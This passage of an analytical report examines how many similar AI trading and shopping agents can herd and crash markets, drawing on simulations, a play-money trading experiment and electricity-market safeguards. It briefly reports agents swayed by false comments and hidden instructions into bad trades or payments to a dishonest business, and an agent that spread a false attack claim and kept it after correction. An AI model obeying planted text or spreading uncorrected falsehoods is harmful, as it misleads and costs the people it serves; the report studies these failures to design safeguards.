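By the formula, a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, should lower the price by $2.50, and one that sells them in four minutes should lower it by $6.25. In the simulation, the ten-minute sale lowered the price by 2.6 per cent. After the fake report, 400 DeepSeek agents holding a total of 120,000 shares pushed the price down by 9.6 per cent. This fall was larger than the formula gives because each agent sold all its shares in one order, and because each order moves the price more when the market is already volatile.

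| DeepSeek agents | Runs in which the price fell by at least 5% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 | 100% |

The number of agents needed to crash the market grew roughly in proportion to its depth. At five times the depth, 1,500 agents crashed it in every run. That is about 1 per cent of the agent-run trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, though the comparison assumes that all 1,500 trade the same stock on the same model's decisions.

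Giving agents different cycle times raises the number a market can handle, but a large enough group still crashes it. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13 per cent of runs instead of all of them, but 600 agents crashed it in 97 per cent.

The same ratio matters when agents compete for a resource instead of trading. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models decide repeatedly whether to use a resource that could serve only some of them at once, such as a set of charging points. Varied models that learned from their results overloaded the resource more often than agents that tried at random when it could serve fewer than about half the agents, but almost never overloaded it when it could serve well over half. The comparison favored the random agents,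 because Johnson set their probability of trying to the share of agents that the resource could serve.

Overload has also happened outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) cites a case in which AI crawlers, competing to download training data, accidentally took some small code-hosting websites offline. The same traffic might have had little effect on a large website.

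### The flash crash of 2010

In May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered within the hour. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) put the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion and attribute the crash to algorithms that moved together because they followed similar rules. Wang and Saxena also point to a large sell program and to buyers becoming scarcer as prices grew more volatile.

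These explanations are compatible. In the simulated market, one large seller was enough to start a crash, and its depth depended on how other traders' software responded to the falling price. A single program that sold 220,000 shares in five minutes lowered the price by 9.2 per cent with no agents present. The fall reached 17.3 per cent when 400 DeepSeek agents could react to it, but stayed at 9.2 per cent with 400 Luna agents, because Luna did not trade on price changes alone.

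There is little other evidence on large agents. In the main experiments with language-model traders, every agent had the same amount to trade, so those experiments cannot show what one dominant agent would do. However, 400 small accounts that follow one model can have much the same effect as one large seller. In Australia, a battery's bids were sometimes better explained by which company provided its software than by which company owned it. A regulator that looks only for large accounts could therefore miss concentration that comes from shared models or software.

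### Why an average can miss a crash

US exchanges pause trading in a stock when its price moves too far too fast. Wang and Saxena simulated a version of this rule in which the price cannot move more than 5 per cent from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds.

Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. The five-minute average is then $96.80, so the lower limit is $91.96, and the price has never reached it. A sudden drop of the same size would have hit the limit at $95. In the simulation, the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, and the fake report did not trigger the pause in any of 300 runs.

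The price then recovered within minutes, so daily closing prices would show almost no sign of the fall. In such runs, the agents had sold 63 per cent of their investors' shares at least 5 per cent below what they were worth.

The prediction about averages holds here, but the remedy is different. Swings in the electricity imbalance cancel out within a quarter-hour, so a shorter settlement period would reveal more of them. The exchange's average fails because it follows the price down, and a shorter average would follow the price more closely. During the steady fall in the example, the price would never be more than about $1 below a one-minute average. An exchange would do better to compare the price with a level fixed before the fall, or to measure how fast the price is falling.

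### Agents that make the same trades

The most realistic test of simultaneous moves is an experiment from October 2026. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents $100,000 each in play money and let them trade at live US share prices for seven trading days. The agents ran on four models, with five groups of ten per model. For each model, one group worked in isolation, while agents in the other four could post on a message board or read one another's notes.

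All 50 agents that ran on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chip company TSM, 46 of them on the first day. Five of the isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second. They could not have copied one another, so the shared model, instructions and news were enough to produce the same trade.

Groups that could communicate sold together more often. The table gives the share of sales that came within 30 minutes of another group member's sale of the same stock.

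| Model | Isolated group | Four communicating groups |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 53–91% |
| Grok 4.6 | 31% | 40–75% |
| Opus 5.5 | 53% | 62–71% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34% | 60–83% |

Each combination of model and channel had only one group, so chance events within a group could explain some of the differences. But the differences went in the same direction in all 16 comparisons, which is hard to explain by chance alone. Most of these sales were fresh decisions, and few came from orders that execute automatically at a preset price.

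The influence seems to have worked slowly. The platform started the agents in a different order each morning, so only some could see a colleague's new post before trading. Seeing the post made an agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse its wording but had no detectable effect on that morning's trades. Trading rules took one to four trading days to reach almost everyone in a group. On one message board, all ten Opus agents moved the price at which they would automatically sell TSM to between $438 and $442, and eight chose exactly $440. A fall below $440 would have made most of them sell at once, much as a shared price threshold starts many batteries together. But play-money orders do not move prices, so the experiment could not show how such a sale would affect the market.

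Using different models may help less in other markets than it does in electricity. Australian batteries with different bidding software hardly moved together. Wang and Saxena mixed their three language models in one market, but 200 agents still crashed it in 92 per cent of runs after the fake report, in large part because every model interpreted the shared news in a similar way.

### Who profits from the harm

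Lips and Lens give a reason why electricity firms may not correct a harmful habit. In their repeated game, the two firms often settled into strategies that still occasionally caused an overreaction. Neither firm had a reason to change, because its overall earnings remained satisfactory.

A result from Johnson seems to confirm this outside electricity. When the resource could serve only one of the seven agents, one type of agent won 84 per cent of rounds, while the system was overloaded in 91.5 per cent. But an agent also won by staying out of an overloaded round, so the successful agents must have won mainly by staying out while others overloaded the system.

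In the simulated stock market with 400 agents, the agents' own investors lost 5.2 per cent of their holdings in the crash that followed the fake report. An attacker who had bet on a fall would have profited, but the investors would have had a good reason to switch the agents off. The play-money traders did not profit from moving together either. Their accounts together gained 0.6 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for a fund that tracks the US market, and losses on widely shared semiconductor holdings accounted for much of the gap.

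The prediction therefore depends heavily on who bears the cost. Battery owners can keep earning while the grid operator pays for extra reserves, and a company whose crawler overloads a website does not pay for the outage. Traders who sell during a crash they caused lose money, so they should learn faster, although a single crash may do the damage before they learn.

### Where the comparison fails

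In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) worked through a smart grid scenario that includes herding, tacit collusion, chaotic prices and AI agents that develop their own way of communicating. The study identifies possible risks but does not measure how likely they are. The researchers also warn against applying conclusions from one field to another, because a financial collapse has a structure that probably does not occur elsewhere.

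Electricity differs most from other markets in that its supply and demand must physically balance. An operator can see within seconds whether supply exceeds demand, so everyone can agree that a swing was harmful. Nobody can measure the true value of a share in this way. The simulations fix that value in advance, but when a price falls by 9 per cent on a real exchange, the people running it do not know whether the agents have made a mistake or the company is in trouble.

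Electricity firms also have to register, and meters record what they deliver. Eschenbaum matched Australian batteries to their software using only public sources. In stock trading or restaurant booking, an outsider usually cannot tell whether an agent placed an order or made a reservation, let alone which model the agent uses. Evidence of herding will be harder to collect in those markets, so failing to find it will be a weaker sign that agents are not herding.

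Grid operators have unusual authority over their markets; AEMO, for example, was able to suspend the whole Australian market in 2022. An exchange can stop trading in a share, but no one has similar power over all the shopping agents on the internet. Most markets can be paused without serious harm, though, while a grid has to stay in balance every second.

Language-model agents can also be swayed by persuasive text, which has no effect on a battery optimiser that reads only prices and measurements. Ross and colleagues gave simulated traders a roughly accurate estimate of a stock's value, along with eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every order moved the price towards the true value when the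 comments were neutral, but only 42 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did when the comments were false. The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures obedience to instructions in the text.

Agents that communicate can spread errors. In the experiment by Fayaz and colleagues, a DeepSeek agent mistook a retrospective article about an attack in Kuwait for news of a new one. It published the claim as a reason to keep its energy shares, and a second agent repeated the claim within two and a half minutes. Another agent checked the story and posted a correction five minutes later. The first agent received the correction the next day, but when the experiment ended, its notes still described the attack as new.

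Shopping agents showed a different weakness in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market in which some agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers and others represented the businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and rarely choosing the third. This gave faster businesses an advantage of 10 to 30 times. A business in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from cutting its prices. Neither side learned from earlier transactions, so the experiment could not test whether businesses would compete on speed rather than price, or whether customers' agents would learn to wait.

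### Whether more capable agents would stabilise the market

More capable agents might hold back because they foresee that others will react to the same news. They should also recognise false reports more often and know more about what a stock is worth. In Australia's energy market, battery owners already earn more if they can predict their rivals, since stored energy is worth most once the other batteries are empty.

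Some evidence supports this. In simulations without false comments, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to true value as language models replaced random traders. This is a weak test, because random traders ignore value and the models received an estimate of it. In the Microsoft marketplace, fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some smaller models sent all their payments to the dishonest business.

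A few agents also noticed the danger of acting alike. An Opus agent in the play-money experiment warned its group that if everyone sold the same energy fund, the group would become "one levered semis bet", meaning a single large gamble on semiconductors. Members of that group chose different selling prices to avoid all selling at once. In one Grok group, at least five agents avoided stocks because their colleagues already held them. That group's holdings overlapped little, and it had the highest return of the 20 groups, but one group's result over seven days is weak evidence that the strategy works.

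Evidence also suggests that capability makes agents more alike. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value. The remainders were more similar between pairs of capable models than between pairs of weaker ones. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference.

Similarity matters because independent errors cancel out in a large group and shared ones do not. If each agent's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error of N agents is

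(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half the variance. The link with capability is less certain than the published statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models and so are not independent.

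Better prediction may also not help when success depends on acting differently from the others. Suppose four agents share a resource that can serve two, and all four study the same history. If they reason alike, each concludes that there will be room, and all four try at once. If they instead ignore the history and each toss a coin to decide, they overload the resource only when three or four of them try, which happens 31.25 per cent of the time.

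Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested language models in this game. Smaller models overloaded the resource in 53.8 per cent of rounds and larger ones in 72.5 per cent, though the researchers concede that the two sets of runs may also have differed in the agents' instructions and in how much randomness they used. The 72.5 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with another of their results. They place 19 of 20 large-model agents from four-agent games in a category whose members contributed to overload in only 21 per cent of rounds on average. Every overload takes at least three of the four agents, so at an overload rate of 72.5 per cent the average agent would have to contribute in at least 54 per cent of rounds.

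The instructions seem to have mattered more than the size of the model. In games where three agents shared a resource with room for one, large models with optimistic instructions caused overload in 89 per cent of rounds. Large models with cautious instructions did so in 25 per cent, about the rate expected by chance. But some cautious agents avoided overload by hardly ever using the resource, which left capacity idle.

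More capable agents did not reliably resist false news either. In tests by Wang and Saxena, Luna refused to act on two of four historical hoaxes, usually because the news was unconfirmed, but it sold everything after a fake company press release. Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of cases after a false 2013 report that Barack Obama had been injured in an attack, but in 96 per cent when the researchers changed his name to "the President". It probably recognised the old hoax without being able to judge a new one. Faster decisions alone were enough to worsen a simulated 2010-style crash, which deepened from 17.3 to 35.9 per cent when DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes.

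Developers could instead design agents to cooperate. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) describes two households that each want to run an appliance at the same time. If both do, each pays $500. If one switches to another time, both pay $250 for electricity, but the one that switches also bears $300 of inconvenience. Switching would raise a household's own cost from $500 to $550, so neither switches, even though their combined cost would fall from $1,000 to $800. If they took turns switching, each household's cost would average $400.

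The scheduling agents learn with an extra reward for taking turns, which they can calculate from total demand and prices without any information about the other household. In one version of the model, this cut costs by about 25 per cent. When only one side used such agents, both sides still paid less than if nobody did. But if future savings counted for little, the side without agents gained more, because the adopters did more of the rescheduling. Each household would then prefer the other to adopt first. The theory covers two groups playing a simple game, and it is not yet known whether turn-taking would last among thousands of households with different appliances.

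On this evidence, capability helps most when an agent can find the right answer by itself, such as whether a restaurant's award is real. It helps much less when the right action depends on what thousands of similar agents are about to do. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from experiments with artificial groups. New rules helped when they repaired how a group built up shared information. They lost their advantage when their signals were uninformative or impossible to check, or when a stronger model could do the same work directly. However capable a trading agent is, it cannot see the orders that others are about to send, so rules should keep an advantage in trading. These conclusions may not hold for newer models, since many of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025.

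### Which electricity safeguards carry over

| Electricity safeguard | Counterpart for AI agents | Who could impose it | Evidence outside electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power limits on each device | Limits on orders and losses that the model cannot override | Brokers and financial regulators | strong effect in simulation |
| Random delays and ramp limits | Different trading cycles, or orders split into parts | Brokers and software providers | a crash needs more agents, but still happens |
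| Market suspension | Trading pauses | Exchanges | missed every crash after the fake report in simulation |
| Bids collected before a price is set | Offers held until a deadline and shown together | Marketplace operators | none |
| Reserves under an operator's control | No close counterpart in most markets | – | – |
| Compulsory metering of every participant | No counterpart across separate platforms | – | – |

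The evidence best supports limits that operate outside the model. Wang and Saxena tested a rule that blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for the model to respond. It reduced the fall after the fake report from about 9.6 to 1.1 per cent. The electricity record is a reason to check what happens when all the agents restart together, but no deep second fall followed within the simulated hour. However, the rule sometimes stops agents when nothing is wrong, which happened 2.4 times per calm hour with 400 Gemini agents.

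The effect of a loss limit depends on what happens when an agent reaches it. Stopping an agent after a 3 per cent loss kept the agents from deepening the simulated 2010-style crash. A rule that sold the agent's shares at the same point deepened the crash. Under that rule, the price lost more than half its value in 400 of the 450 simulated shocks, because every round of selling triggered the rule for more agents.

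Regulators already have some of the powers they would need. A US rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. None of the 15 academic trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a way to stop trading without first consulting the model. The published code cannot send orders to a broker by itself, so anyone who connected it to a real account would still be subject to the broker's limits.

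However, those limits apply to one customer or firm at a time. If 400 agents each sell 300 shares, they can crash a thinly traded stock even though each stays far below any sensible credit limit. The proposed Dutch ramp limit has the same weakness, because enough batteries can cause a large swing while each obeys it.

Online marketplaces could borrow more from electricity auctions. If the operator collected offers for a minute and showed them to the customer's agent together, a fast reply would no longer bring an advantage. Nobody has tested this in the Microsoft marketplace, and an agent might favour the first offer on the list. But the strongest models in the experiment showed little bias based on the order of search results, which is a reason to expect that grouping offers would work.

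Most of these markets have no equivalent of a system operator, who can see the combined response and act on it. A large broker comes closest, since it could measure how many of its agent-run accounts are selling the same stock and slow their orders when the total becomes too large for the market. It would not see the agents that trade through its competitors, so a regulator or an exchange would have to combine the figures from different brokers.
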